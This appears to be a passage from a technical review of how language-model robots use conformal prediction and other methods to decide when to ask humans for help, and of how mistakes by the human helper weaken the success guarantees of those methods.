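The differences make sense because a language model can work out that a receptacle is probably a bowl, but it cannot tell whether "a few" means two or three. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out more generally that a robot using KnowNo cannot check for itself what the user meant by an ambiguous instruction.

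Simpler ways of using the language model were less successful. When the researchers told it to list the options that might be right, the robot completed only 35% of the tasks with spatial ambiguity. Having the model label its own plan "certain" or "uncertain" worked well at some success rates, but the user could not choose which success rate to aim for. Combining the answers from 20 different prompts was sometimes as good as KnowNo, but it took 20 times as much computing.

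### The sorting arm and the kitchen robot

In the physical experiments, the researchers counted a plan success when the robot settled on the right actions, with help if necessary, and a task success when it also carried them out. They adjusted Simple Set to have about the same plan success as KnowNo, so that the two methods would differ mainly in how much help they needed.

| Robot and method | Target | Plan success | Task success | Help rate (share of tasks) |
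|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting arm, no help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Sorting arm, Simple Set | Adjusted | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting arm, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Kitchen robot, no help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Kitchen robot, Simple Set | Adjusted | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen robot, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |

The sorting arm had to put three toy foods on a blue plate or a green one, depending on whether a simulated person liked them. The person had a fixed list of 14 foods they liked and 14 they disliked. They mostly preferred healthy food, with exceptions such as a dislike of peaches. The language model was given only ten of these preferences and had to guess the rest or ask.

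KnowNo asked for help on 58% of steps, compared with 72% for Simple Set. A person who has to help with 58% of steps still has to stay nearby, and the arm needed an answer at least once in 92% of tasks. Both methods nearly doubled the success rate, but they involved the person in almost every task.

KnowNo's plan success was 76%, close to its target of 75%, and the researchers describe it as precise. But they ran only 50 trials with each method, so chance alone could easily have moved the result by six points in either direction. The 200-trial simulations are a better test of whether KnowNo meets its target.

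A real robot fetched, stored and threw away objects from a counter in a real office kitchen. Its seven types of instruction ranged from clear ("Bring me a Coke") to ambiguous ("Put the Coke in the drawer", when there were two drawers). Each scenario had a goal that determined which answers were right. Ren and colleagues do not describe any participants, and they say they assumed in their experiments that the human helped faithfully, so here too the help was correct by assumption.

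The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of tasks, though most of the seven types of instruction did not really require a question. Some were clear, and others, like "Bring me a cola", allowed any of several answers. Several depended on common sense, as in the microwave example, where only the plastic bowl is safe. The drawer instructions were the main type that depended on something only the person knew. Many of the robot's questions therefore probably made up for gaps in the model's knowledge. The researchers used PaLM-2L, a language model from 2023, and a current model would probably need to ask much less often.

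The paper's comparison of models supports this. Replacing PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E whatever the options were, raised the help rate from 67% to 86%, while plan success stayed at 87%. As the theory predicts, the guarantee held with a worse model because the person made more of the choices.

A version of PaLM-2L with extra training in following instructions also kept its help rate at 67%, but its lists were shorter, averaging 1.86 options instead of 2.22. This distinction matters because KnowNo minimises the number of options, not the number of interruptions, and it does even that only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose a robot has two tasks. If it lists one option for the first and three for the second, it interrupts the person once. If it lists two for each, the average is the same, but it interrupts them twice. Hoque and colleagues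 counted each switch of attention as a separate burden, and by that standard the first case is better. Ren and colleagues suggest reducing interruptions directly as future work.

They also tried KnowNo on a robot with two arms, neither of which could reach the whole table. Every instruction was ambiguous. For example, a person might ask the robot to pass them a mango without saying which side of the table they were on. The robot asked for help in nine of ten physical trials and succeeded in nine.

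### Conditions on the guarantee

KnowNo's guarantee applies only if future scenarios resemble the calibration set. Ren and colleagues drew their calibration and test scenarios from the same list of possibilities, so this condition held in their experiments. It may not hold in a home, where people buy new bowls and guests give instructions in their own way. According to *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), conformal guarantees do not strictly hold once a robot is in use, because its surroundings, operators' behaviour and hardware change over time.

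*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system designed to miss 5% of failures. If the researchers' data included no runs that started in the upper half of the room, the system missed many more failures as such runs became common. If these runs made up at least a quarter of the data, the miss rate stayed near 5%, even when their frequency later changed. This suggests that KnowNo's calibration set should include every kind of instruction the robot is likely to receive, even if the proportions are wrong.

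The text given to the language model also has to describe the objects correctly. If the camera software overlooks the plastic bowl, the model may offer only the metal one, and the robot may not ask. The sorting arm's software had trouble telling peanut butter from a meat patty because both were dark, so the researchers avoided putting them in the same scene. Some later systems, such as the one in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), apply conformal prediction to a model that can process images.

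The robot must also be able to carry out the action. The sorting arm rarely failed at this, partly because the researchers put clear tape on toys like the donut and the waffle so that its suction gripper could hold them. The kitchen robot carried out its actions correctly only about 86% of the time. The statistical part of the method worked, since plan success was 87% against a target of 85%, but the failed actions lowered task success to 76%, short of the 85% a user would have asked for.

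Ren and colleagues list as a limitation that "the human needs to faithfully provide help when the robot needs it", and they propose that future work could include human error in the calculation. The conference version does not list this limitation, although it does mention that the method ignores possible human error. The kitchen trials show how often the robot's actions worked, but none of the experiments measured how often a person would choose the right option from the robot's list.

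## What the conformal guarantee loses when the person chooses wrongly

KnowNo's proof counts a task as a success whenever the right option is on the list, because it assumes that the person will then pick it. Suppose instead that people sometimes pick something else. Let $e$ be the probability that the person fails to choose the right option when it is on a list of several. For a single decision,

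$$P(\text{success}) = P(y \in C) - e \cdot P(y \in C,\ |C| > 1)$$

The first term is coverage, which conformal prediction keeps at $1-\epsilon$ or above. The second is the share of decisions that the person spoils. It cannot be more than $e$ times the help rate $h$, which here means the share of decisions at which the robot asks. Therefore

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\epsilon) - eh$$

KnowNo's kitchen robot had a target success rate of 85% and asked for help in 67% of its tasks. If its users had chosen wrongly one time in ten, the guarantee would have dropped to about 78%.

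This calculation is an illustration, not a result from Ren and colleagues, and the 10% is invented. It treats each task as one decision and assumes that a wrong choice always makes the task fail, with no chance to correct it. The error rate also has to be an average over the lists the robot shows, which may be harder than a typical question. The loss could be slightly smaller than the formula gives, because the person can only turn a success into a failure if the right option is on the list. If coverage were exactly 85% and the robot asked whenever the right option was missing, the success rate would be about 80%.

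### When a stricter target stops helping

An owner who expects mistakes might compensate by setting a higher target. That lowers the threshold, so the lists get longer and the robot asks more often. If the error rate $e$ stays the same, the higher target is still a net gain unless the help rate rises by more than $1/e$ points for each extra point of coverage. With a 10% error rate, the help rate would have to rise by more than ten points for each point of coverage, which is unlikely unless the target is already close to 100%.

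But the error rate probably won't stay the same. A longer list has more wrong options, and a person who answers more questions may read each one less carefully. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

| Target | Help rate | Guarantee if the error rate stays at 10% | Error rate if it rises | Guarantee if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 67% | 78% | 10% | 78% |
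| 90% | 78% | 82% | 13% | 80% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 18% | 79% |
| 99% | 100% | 89% | 25% | 74% |

When the error rate rises, the best target in the table is 90%. A robot with a 99% target asks for help every time but has a weaker guarantee than one with an 85% target.

Asking is also pointless if the person is less reliable than the robot. Suppose that in the cases where the robot is unsure, the model's top-ranked option is right 70% of the time and the person chooses correctly 65% of the time. The robot would do better to act on the top-ranked option without asking. KnowNo never makes this comparison because it assumes a perfect helper, who would always be at least as reliable as the robot.

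### Several requests in one task

When a task involves several decisions, each request is another opportunity for a mistake. The bound becomes

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\epsilon) - em$$

where $m$ is the average number of requests in a task. The sorting arm had a target of 75% and asked for help on 58% of steps. Over three decisions, that comes to 1.74 requests per task, so a 10% error rate would reduce the guarantee to about 58%.

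This bound holds whether or not the mistakes are independent, but the share of tasks they actually spoil depends on how they are spread. If each task has three requests and the person gets 10% of answers wrong, independent mistakes will spoil about 27% of tasks. The same number of mistakes will spoil only 10% if they all fall in the same tasks, perhaps because the person has mixed up the two plates.

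### Wrong labels and missed halts

People can also make mistakes before the robot starts work, when they label the calibration set. Conformal prediction then guarantees that the list will contain the option the labeller would have marked, even if that option is wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong, coverage of the right option could be up to five points below the target.

The effect depends on which mistakes the labeller makes. Suppose 20 of 400 labels are wrong, and the model gave all 20 of those options very low probabilities. The program still sets its threshold at the 341st-lowest nonconformity score, but only 380 of the scores now belong to right answers. The lists would contain the right option about 90% of the time instead of 85%, so the robot would be safer than its owner requested and would ask more questions than necessary. Mistakes are dangerous when the model shares them. If the labeller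 and the model both wrongly favour the top drawer, the wrong labels get low nonconformity scores and the threshold falls. The lists then get shorter, and the robot may act without asking when it should have checked.

In a third kind of mistake, the person accepts a wrong option instead of halting the robot. The task fails either way, so the guarantee doesn't change, but the robot takes more wrong actions.

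Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks with a target success rate of 85% and asks for help on 67 of them. The right option is missing from its list in 15 tasks, and the robot acts alone in five of these and asks in the other ten. With a perfect helper, this leads to five wrong actions and ten halts. If the person instead accepts a wrong option in half of the ten cases where they should halt, and picks wrongly in 10% of the 57 cases where the right option is listed, successes fall from 85 to about 79 and wrong actions roughly triple, from five to about 16. If the wrong action is putting metal in a microwave, the increase in wrong actions matters more than the drop in successes.

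### How accurately people choose from conformal lists

All of this depends on the error rate, and people can make many mistakes even when the right answer is in front of them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 450 paid participants were each given one of three tasks. Some identified everyday objects, such as a bottle opener or a bandage, in photographs taken from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds. Some chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, and others chose the category of a name in a Wikipedia sentence. The emotion task had ten possible answers and the other two had 20 each.

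In each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable answers, and 50 saw a conformal list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. They told participants this rate and let them choose an answer that was not on the list.

People gave more correct answers with conformal lists than with lists of three in every task, and more than with no help. They were clearly faster with conformal lists only when categorising names.

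On the emotion task, participants with conformal lists were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three answers. The conformal list contained the right answer about 92% of the time, so even if every correct response came from the list, people missed the right answer in more than a third of those cases. That figure includes lists with only one answer, which were the easiest, so the error rate on longer lists was probably higher.

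The model alone was more accurate than people using its conformal lists on the emotion task, where its first choice was right 67.2% of the time, and at categorising names. On those two tasks, a system that always asked a person would have made more mistakes than one that never asked. People with the lists beat the model at identifying objects. However, the model was particularly bad at a few classes of object, such as batteries and blankets, and on those its lists tended to make people less accurate than people without help.

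The trial also supports the idea that longer lists cause more mistakes. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with lists that averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The difference could be chance, because each figure has a standard error of more than a point, but a plausible reason is that the new settings produced fewer one-answer lists. Even people who couldn't see the lists were less accurate on the examples with long ones, so many of the examples that were hard for the model were also hard for people. If the same is true for a robot, it will ask for help mainly when its helper is least reliable.

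The error rates themselves should not be applied to robots. Participants were trying to match labels that other people had chosen, and nobody can be certain what a stranger meant by a Reddit comment, whereas someone who has asked for a drink knows which one they want. When a robot asks about the user's own wishes, its uncertainty may be unrelated to the user's. The comparison is closer when the robot asks about a fact, such as which bowl is safe in a microwave. Participants also had nothing else to do and learned the right answer after every response, which might make them more accurate than a busy person at home. They never had to reject a whole list and stop a machine.

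Cresswell and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Straitouri and others to choose the error rate that makes the expert most accurate, instead of fixing it in advance. That would directly address the problem of an overly strict target. But the original tests used simulated experts, and a robot's owner would need to know how accuracy changes with the length of the list.

A person may also know things that the model does not. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the guarantee is based on the model's information, so its probabilities can be wrong given what a better-informed person knows. If the user can see that the plastic bowl is cracked, a guarantee of 85% coverage is little help in judging the list they are looking at.

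### Better lists for an assumed perfect helper

In later methods, researchers have mostly tried to make the robot ask less often or offer better options. Both changes would reduce the damage from human error, even though the researchers designed and tested them with perfect helpers.

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) have the language model reason about an instruction before it scores the options. They first show the model 400 example tasks with the valid options marked and have it explain why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program retrieves the three most similar examples and adds them to the model's prompt. Conformal prediction then works as it does in KnowNo.

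The researchers tested this on 200 household instructions that emphasised safety, using GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning with conformal prediction | Introspective planning without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List includes what the user wanted | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Robot asks for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Robot asks although the instruction is clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
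| List includes an option that breaks the instruction | 51.0% | 27.5% | 5.5% |

Liang and colleagues call the first row the success rate, so they too assume that the person picks correctly. If people answered 10% of requests wrongly, KnowNo's success rate would fall to about 77% and introspective planning's to about 81%, widening the gap from 3 points to more than 4.

The last row matters more with a fallible helper. In the researchers' example, a robot asked for a soda offers a Coke, a Sprite and an apple. A perfect helper ignores the apple, so the apple has no effect on KnowNo's guarantee. A distracted person might pick it or be confused by the question.

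The version without conformal prediction did best on three of the four measures but offers no guarantee, which the researchers present as a trade-off. Once people can make mistakes, the trade-off looks worse for conformal prediction, because the guarantee no longer covers the whole task and the longer lists still take up the user's time.

### Teams of robots

With several robots, the number of requests for help can grow quickly. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner for teams of up to 15 household robots. The robots take turns choosing an action, and each reads what the others have chosen before it chooses. The language model scores 28 possible actions for each robot, and conformal prediction determines which ones to keep.

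If a robot has more than one option left, it can first have the team plan again in a different order. The researchers tried this in five scenarios where a robot would have needed help, and one new order solved the problem in two. When reordering fails, a person chooses from the list or halts the operation. If several options would work, the person must choose the one with the highest model score, so the robot also has to display the scores.

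The proof assumes "users who faithfully provide help". With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90%, the robots produced correct plans in 94.6% of missions and asked for help with 4.4% of decisions. With a target of 95%, they produced correct plans in 96.6% of missions and asked for help with 8.1% of decisions.

Even these low help rates can produce several questions in a mission with many decisions. Ten robots that each make five decisions would together ask about 2.2 questions per mission at the lower target and 4.1 at the higher one. Under the bound for several requests, the higher target gives a weaker guarantee than the lower one if people answer more than about 2.7% of questions wrongly. Even a very careful person could exceed that threshold, which depends on the length of the mission.

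### Limiting the help rate as well

KnowNo lets the user choose how often the right option may be missing, but not how often the robot may ask. Risk-calibrated interactive planning (RCIP) limits both. Lidard, Pham and colleagues designed it for robots that have to guess what a nearby person is trying to do (*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, 2024). The robot predicts several possible intentions, works out the best response to each, and asks only if the responses differ. For example, if it cannot tell whether the person is sorting "vegetables" or "produce", but both go in the same bin, it does not ask.

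The program tries many combinations of a score threshold and a "temperature", which controls how sharply the model's scores favour its first choice. It tests each combination on 400 calibration scenarios and keeps the combinations that meet the limits with 99% confidence. If the user demands very few mistakes and very few questions, every combination may fail, and the user learns that the robot cannot meet both limits.

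Limits on both rates would allow a guaranteed minimum success rate even with a fallible helper. For a single decision, if the right action is missing from the prediction set at most 15% of the time, the robot asks for help at most 30% of the time, and the person answers wrongly 10% of the time when asked, the success rate is at least 82%. KnowNo cannot guarantee this in advance because it does not limit the help rate $h$. For tasks with several steps, RCIP's limit on help is looser because a wrong action can lead to situations that the calibration set did not cover.

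In one simulation, a robot car and a simulated human driver had to cross a room through five narrow hallways without meeting head-on. RCIP succeeded in 86% of tasks and asked for help in 27%, while KnowNo succeeded in 87% and asked in 58%. If the driver had answered wrongly in 10% of the tasks where the robot asked for help, and each wrong answer had caused a failure, RCIP would have had the higher success rate, at about 83% compared with about 81% for KnowNo.

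RCIP's advantage over KnowNo was smaller on physical robots. When a robot arm helped to sort household objects, RCIP asked for help in 87% of tasks and KnowNo in 98%.

Lidard and colleagues assume that a robot cannot take a wrong action after asking for help. They also list as a limitation that people must be able to put their intentions into words. In RCIP, the person states an intention instead of choosing from a list, so they cannot pick the wrong option by accident, but they can still describe their intention poorly.

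*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* drops KnowNo's requirement that the person choose the acceptable option with the highest score. It calibrates with the lowest-scoring acceptable option, so every acceptable option should appear on the list and the person can pick any of them. This makes the list longer. The system also rewrites the instruction to include the person's answer and uses the new version for later steps. If the person says "left" but means "right", those steps follow an instruction that contains the mistake.

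### An expert who changes

KnowNo calibrates once and then keeps the same threshold, which is a problem if the person changes their mind about how to do the task. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConformalDAgger, which instead adjusts its uncertainty estimates while the robot works. It is for robots that learn from a person taking over control, so the helper supplies a movement instead of choosing from a list.

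At each step, the robot predicts an action, such as the next position of its hand, and computes an interval around it that should contain the action the expert would have taken. If the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks for help. The expert can also step in without being asked.

The rule for changing the width of the interval is

$$q_{t+1} = \begin{cases} q_t + \dfrac{(1-\alpha)\,\gamma_t}{p_t} & \text{after a miss} \\[2ex] q_t - \dfrac{\alpha\,\gamma_t}{p_t} & \text{after a hit} \\[2ex] q_t & \text{without feedback} \end{cases}$$

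Here $q_t$ is the distance from the robot's action to the edge of the interval, $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $p_t$ is the probability of getting feedback at step $t$. The share of misses the user will accept is $\alpha$, where a miss means the expert's action falls outside the interval. If the expert does not act at step $t$, there is no feedback and the interval stays the same.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma_t$ is 0.01 and the expert gives feedback 20% of the time, so $p_t$ is 0.2. The edge moves outwards by 0.045 after a miss and inwards by 0.005 after a hit. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and the interval settles at a width that misses about 10% of the time. Dividing by $p_t$ makes each response from the expert count for more when feedback is rare.

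This method guarantees that the average miss rate approaches $\alpha$ over a long run, even if new situations don't resemble old ones or the expert changes. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the run may have to be longer than a robot's task. Their simulated tasks lasted at most 100 steps, and the program reset the interval before each new round.

In the simulation, a robot learned to move a cup to a place that a programmed expert preferred. After five rounds, the expert chose a new place. The share of time the expert spent helping rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, an older method that asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. The copies had all learned the old destination, so they could agree on the wrong place. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and later settled near 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked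 at 100% and settled near 40%. When the expert's preference didn't change, the two methods performed similarly.

The researchers also had a person teach a robot arm to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard. The person first demonstrated straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the switch, and the arm made a clearer zigzag after retraining with it than with EnsembleDAgger.

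ConformalDAgger can adapt when an expert's behavior changes, but it cannot distinguish a change from a mistake because it treats whatever the expert does as correct. If a tired operator makes a clumsy stroke, the interval widens, the robot may ask for more help, and the stroke becomes training data. A mild version of this occurred in the whiteboard test, where small irregularities in the operator's movements made the robot less certain even when the operator kept to straight strokes, though not enough to trigger a request.

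The method handles feedback that comes only sometimes, but the researchers assume that the person always responds when the robot asks. Only interventions the robot didn't ask for are uncertain, and their probability has to be known or estimated. In the whiteboard test, the software controlled that probability by prompting the operator 20% of the time.

### Calibrating with the helper's mistakes included

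Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. They are harder to fit into KnowNo's scheme because they don't produce a short list of actions in words. *INSIGHT* (2025), which trains such models to recognise when they need help, found conformal prediction useful as a baseline but concluded that these models need methods designed for sequences of actions.

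*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, a newer method that calibrates on the outcome of the whole task. A small network estimates how far the robot's next action is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is above a threshold, the expert acts instead. To choose the threshold, the program runs a set of calibration tasks with each candidate value and counts the failures. It keeps the thresholds that pass a statistical test for the user's target, then picks the one that needed the least help.

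This count includes tasks that fail because the expert made a mistake, so the guarantee already allows for the expert's errors, provided they occur at the same rate during calibration and in use. KnowNo's guarantee covers only the list, so someone has to subtract the helper's errors afterwards. The theory behind R2-VLA also has a separate term for the probability that the expert would fail if it controlled the whole task.

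The expert in the experiments was another trained policy, and it was clearly not perfect. On the longest set of simulated tasks, it made 66% of the decisions for one robot model, but success rose only from 34.2% to 42.7%. On a set that involved handling different objects, the same model succeeded 72.0% of the time without help and 70.8% when the expert took over at random for 43% of decisions. That difference could be chance, but that much help from a perfect expert would surely have produced a clear gain. When R2-VLA chose when the expert took over, the same amount of help raised success to 78.9%, just short of the 80% target. R2-VLA met its target in the other 11 combinations of robot model and task set.

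Using a person as the expert in R2-VLA would take a lot of time, because the person would have to help the robot through every calibration task again for each candidate threshold. KnowNo's 400 scenarios needed only labels, which took a few hours. The R2-VLA result would also apply only to people who make mistakes about as often as that person did.

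## Wrong answers: simulated noise and human mistakes

Researchers usually simulate a mistaken helper by replacing a perfect helper's answers with wrong ones at a fixed rate. CAVEN's noisy oracle had 25% of its answers replaced this way, and Singh and colleagues did something similar to their route planner's actions. In *Just Ask*, Chi, Eric and colleagues (2019) tried to make the wrong answers more realistic and measured how much harm they did at four levels of noise.

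### Asking for the next move

Their agent follows written instructions from Room-to-Room, which are sometimes too vague. In one run, they did not specify which of the bedrooms ahead to enter. The agent can ask what to do next, and an oracle gives it the next move on the shortest path. The oracle always answers with one of the moves available to the agent, so there are no words to misinterpret.

Chi and colleagues compared two ways of deciding when to ask. A "threshold" agent asks when its two most probable moves are nearly tied:

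$$p_1 - p_2 < d$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of those two moves. A larger $d$ makes the agent ask more often. Engineers can apply the rule to an agent that is already trained.

A "trained" agent can ask for help as an extra action and learns by trial and error when to do so. It gains 2 points for stopping within three metres of the goal and loses 2 for stopping anywhere else. It also loses points for each question and for straying from the route in the instructions. Without the penalty for straying, it asked at every step.

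With correct answers, the agents did as follows in unseen buildings.

| Agent | Questions per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 47.1% |
| Threshold agent, $d$ = 0.2 | 0.96 | 63.3% |
| Threshold agent, $d$ = 0.5 | 1.99 | 80.7% |
| Trained agent, penalty of 0.5 | 0.15 | 49.4% |
| Trained agent, penalty of 0.3 | 1.41 | 67.6% |
| Trained agent, penalty of 0.1 | 1.92 | 73.2% |

The researchers report a gain of at least 15 points from about one question per task. The threshold agent gained 16.2 points in unseen buildings and 14.2 in seen ones. These are large gains for one question, but the runs were short. The threshold agent made about five moves per task, so when it asked two questions, the oracle chose roughly two of the five moves.

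### What the noise cost

To simulate mistakes, Chi and colleagues had the program give a wrong move with probability $C$. They assumed that people who make a mistake usually come close to the right direction, so the program chose among the wrong moves with these probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-|\theta^{*} - \theta_i|}}{\sum_{j} e^{-|\theta^{*} - \theta_j|}}$$

where $\theta^{*}$ is the direction of the right move, $\theta_i$ is the direction of wrong move $i$, and the sum covers all the wrong moves. Suppose there are three wrong moves, at 30, 90 and 180 degrees from the right one. With angles in radians, the program picks them about 70%, 25% and 5% of the time.

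The researchers tested the threshold agent with $d$ = 0.5 and the trained agent with a penalty of 0.1, again in unseen buildings.

| Wrong answers | Threshold agent: success | Questions | Trained agent: success | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 1.92 |
| 10% | 74.3% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 68.8% | 1.99 | 73.1% | 2.69 |
| 30% | 61.9% | 1.99 | 73.2% | 3.55 |
| 40% | 56.2% | 1.94 | 72.2% | 4.44 |

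The threshold agent lost 6.4, 11.9, 18.8 and 24.5 points at the four levels of noise, or about three failed tasks for every ten wrong answers at each level. It never asked more questions to make up for the wrong answers, which suggests that a wrong turn did not lower its confidence. With 40% of answers wrong, it still beat the agent that asked nothing.

The trained agent's performance fell very little, but it needed more than twice as many questions at the highest level of noise. The number of correct answers it received rose from 1.9 to about 2.7 per task.

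Testing only with a perfect helper would have favored the wrong agent for many real users. When all answers are correct and each agent asks about two questions per task, the threshold agent leads by 7.5 points, but when a fifth of the answers are wrong, the trained agent leads by 4.3 points. The second comparison is a little unfair to the threshold agent, because the trained agent asked 2.7 questions per task and Chi and colleagues did not try a larger $d$, which would have let the threshold agent ask more too.

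### When the robot learns from the answers

A wrong direction spoils at most one task, unless the robot keeps the answer and trains on it, in which case the mistake can also affect later tasks.

Chi and colleagues had their agent follow 1,500 instructions in new buildings, asking questions as it went, and then retrained it on the routes it completed. When it followed different routes in the same buildings without asking, it succeeded 55.4% of the time, compared with 50.4% for an agent that had practised on computer-generated instructions. But the answers it received while collecting its training routes came from the perfect oracle.

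Li and Silver (2023), in *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning*, tested what happens when some of the training answers are wrong. Their simulated robot learns what words like "covers" mean by asking an expert yes-or-no questions. In the simplest of their three environments, it places blocks on target regions along a line, and each block must cover its region completely. The robot sets up a borderline case, such as a block that overlaps only part of a region, and asks whether this counts as covering. It trains ten small neural networks on the answers and uses the networks to plan.

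When the program flipped 5% of the answers at random, the robot asked many more questions but solved fewer of the test tasks, and its results varied more from run to run. Li and Silver suspect that wrong answers about "covers" caused most of these problems. With correct answers, 84% of the robot's questions in this environment were about that word, and the boundary between covering and not covering is hard to learn.

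The rule for asking probably made things worse. The robot asks whenever its networks are less than about 99% sure of the answer. If one answer in 20 is wrong, even a robot that predicts the expert's next answer as well as possible will never be more than 95% sure, so the rule gives it reason to keep asking forever. Li and Silver suggest that the robot should estimate separately how much of its uncertainty comes from gaps in what it has learned and how much comes from noise in the answers.

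### Why random mistakes are a mild test

In the *Just Ask* noise model, errors are independent from one answer to the next. An agent that has followed a bad answer can ask again from its new position, where the oracle calculates a new shortest path and will probably answer correctly. The trained agent's steady success rate depends on being able to recover in this way.

Suppose instead that the helper has the wrong room in mind in 40% of tasks and answers perfectly in the rest. The share of wrong answers would be similar, but every answer in those tasks would lead to the same wrong place. If the trained agent failed all of them and kept its 73.2% success rate in the others, it would succeed in about 44% of tasks overall. Chi and colleagues measured 72.2% with independent mistakes, and the agent that never asked reached 47.1%. At a similar error rate, asking can therefore be very useful if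 mistakes are independent, or slightly harmful if they are concentrated in certain tasks.

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, distinguish people from noisy sensors. A robot can average several readings from a sensor, but they assume that a person who is asked the same question several times will give the same answer each time.

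People also make more mistakes on hard cases, whereas $C$ is the same for every question. The threshold agent asks when two moves look equally good, and they may look equally good to a person seeing the same picture. Cresswell and colleagues found a similar overlap between the examples that were hard for their model and for people. A noise rate measured on typical questions would then be too low for the questions a robot asks.

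The type of mistake also depends on what the person can see. When people replaced the planner used by Singh and colleagues, they misjudged distances, an error that random actions do not reproduce. Simulated helpers that favor nearly correct directions also fail to reproduce people who say "left" when they mean "right". If the two turns point in opposite directions, the *Just Ask* formula gives that mistake the lowest probability of all.

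A noise model can also be built into the robot, as in CoBot, a wheeled robot that guided visitors around a university building. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010), CoBot asked the visitor to click on its location on a map when it was lost. It then discarded its previous position estimates and spread new ones around the click in a bell curve, to allow for an imprecise click. This works well if the visitor clicks within a metre or so of the right spot. But the five visitors in the study had never been in the building before, and a newcomer could easily mistake one corridor for another, in which case CoBot would place itself in the wrong corridor with high confidence.

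### Asking three people

An obvious remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If three people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong with probability $e$, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

The first term covers the cases where exactly two people are wrong, and the second covers those where all three are. When $e$ is 10%, the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time, so it removes nearly three-quarters of the mistakes. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when the mistakes are less independent. Each person is wrong 10% of the time in every row.

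| How the mistakes arise | Majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate on every question | 2.8% |
| Half from something that misleads all three people | 5.8% |
| Independently, but mostly on hard questions | 8.1% |
| All from something that misleads all three people | 10% |

In the third row, one question in ten is hard. People get 70% of the hard questions wrong and about 3% of the others. The vote almost eliminates mistakes on the easy questions, but it raises the error rate on the hard ones from 70% to 78%, because most people get those wrong. A robot that asks only about hard cases would do better asking one person than three.

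In the last row, the robot takes up three people's time and gains nothing. This could happen if all three were looking at the same blurred camera image. Showing them different views, or asking someone in the room, would help more than adding voters.

A robot could also learn whom to trust by estimating how often each person answers correctly. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey had a robot make these estimates while working, and tested this in a small simulation with two people who were each right half the time. The robot started by assuming that both were always right and gradually corrected its estimates, without a perfect supervisor to check the answers.

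The robot asks because it does not know where it is, so it cannot be sure whether the answer is correct. This method judges the answer against the robot's own belief about its location. If the robot is confident but wrong, it could lower its accuracy estimate for a person who answered correctly. The method also learns a single accuracy for each person, although someone might be reliable about room numbers and poor at compass directions.

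### Changing the question

The robot can influence how accurate the answers are. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey studied this in two later experiments with people, which Goodwin (2012) summarised for a general audience in *Ask The Right Question*. In the first, participants built things out of blocks while a toy robot asked them about the shapes. In the second, a mobile robot led participants through a building and asked for help finding a room. In both, participants were under time pressure and could ignore the robot, which a hidden person controlled.

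The researchers varied the information the robot gave with its question. It could describe its surroundings, give its best guess, say that it was unsure, or explain what its sensors detected. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both experiments, and it did better than the combination that specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best. Goodwin reports that the robots had to word their questions carefully and give context to get a correct answer. People also took more care when a robot expressed uncertainty, although they didn't seem to notice that it was uncertain.

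Noise models with a fixed error rate don't fit these results well. In *Just Ask*, every question has the same wording and the same chance of a wrong answer, so the agent can learn when to ask but has no reason to learn how to ask. In the experiments with people, the error rate depended partly on the question. A robot that asks "Where am I?" with no context may get a worse answer than one that adds "I can see a kitchen on my left", even from the same person.

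Sharing the robot's best guess might also have a drawback, because someone in a hurry could simply agree with it and repeat the robot's mistake. Asking a person helps most when they are right in cases where the robot is wrong, so a test of question wording should measure accuracy in those cases separately, as well as average accuracy.

### Directions from strangers in Munich

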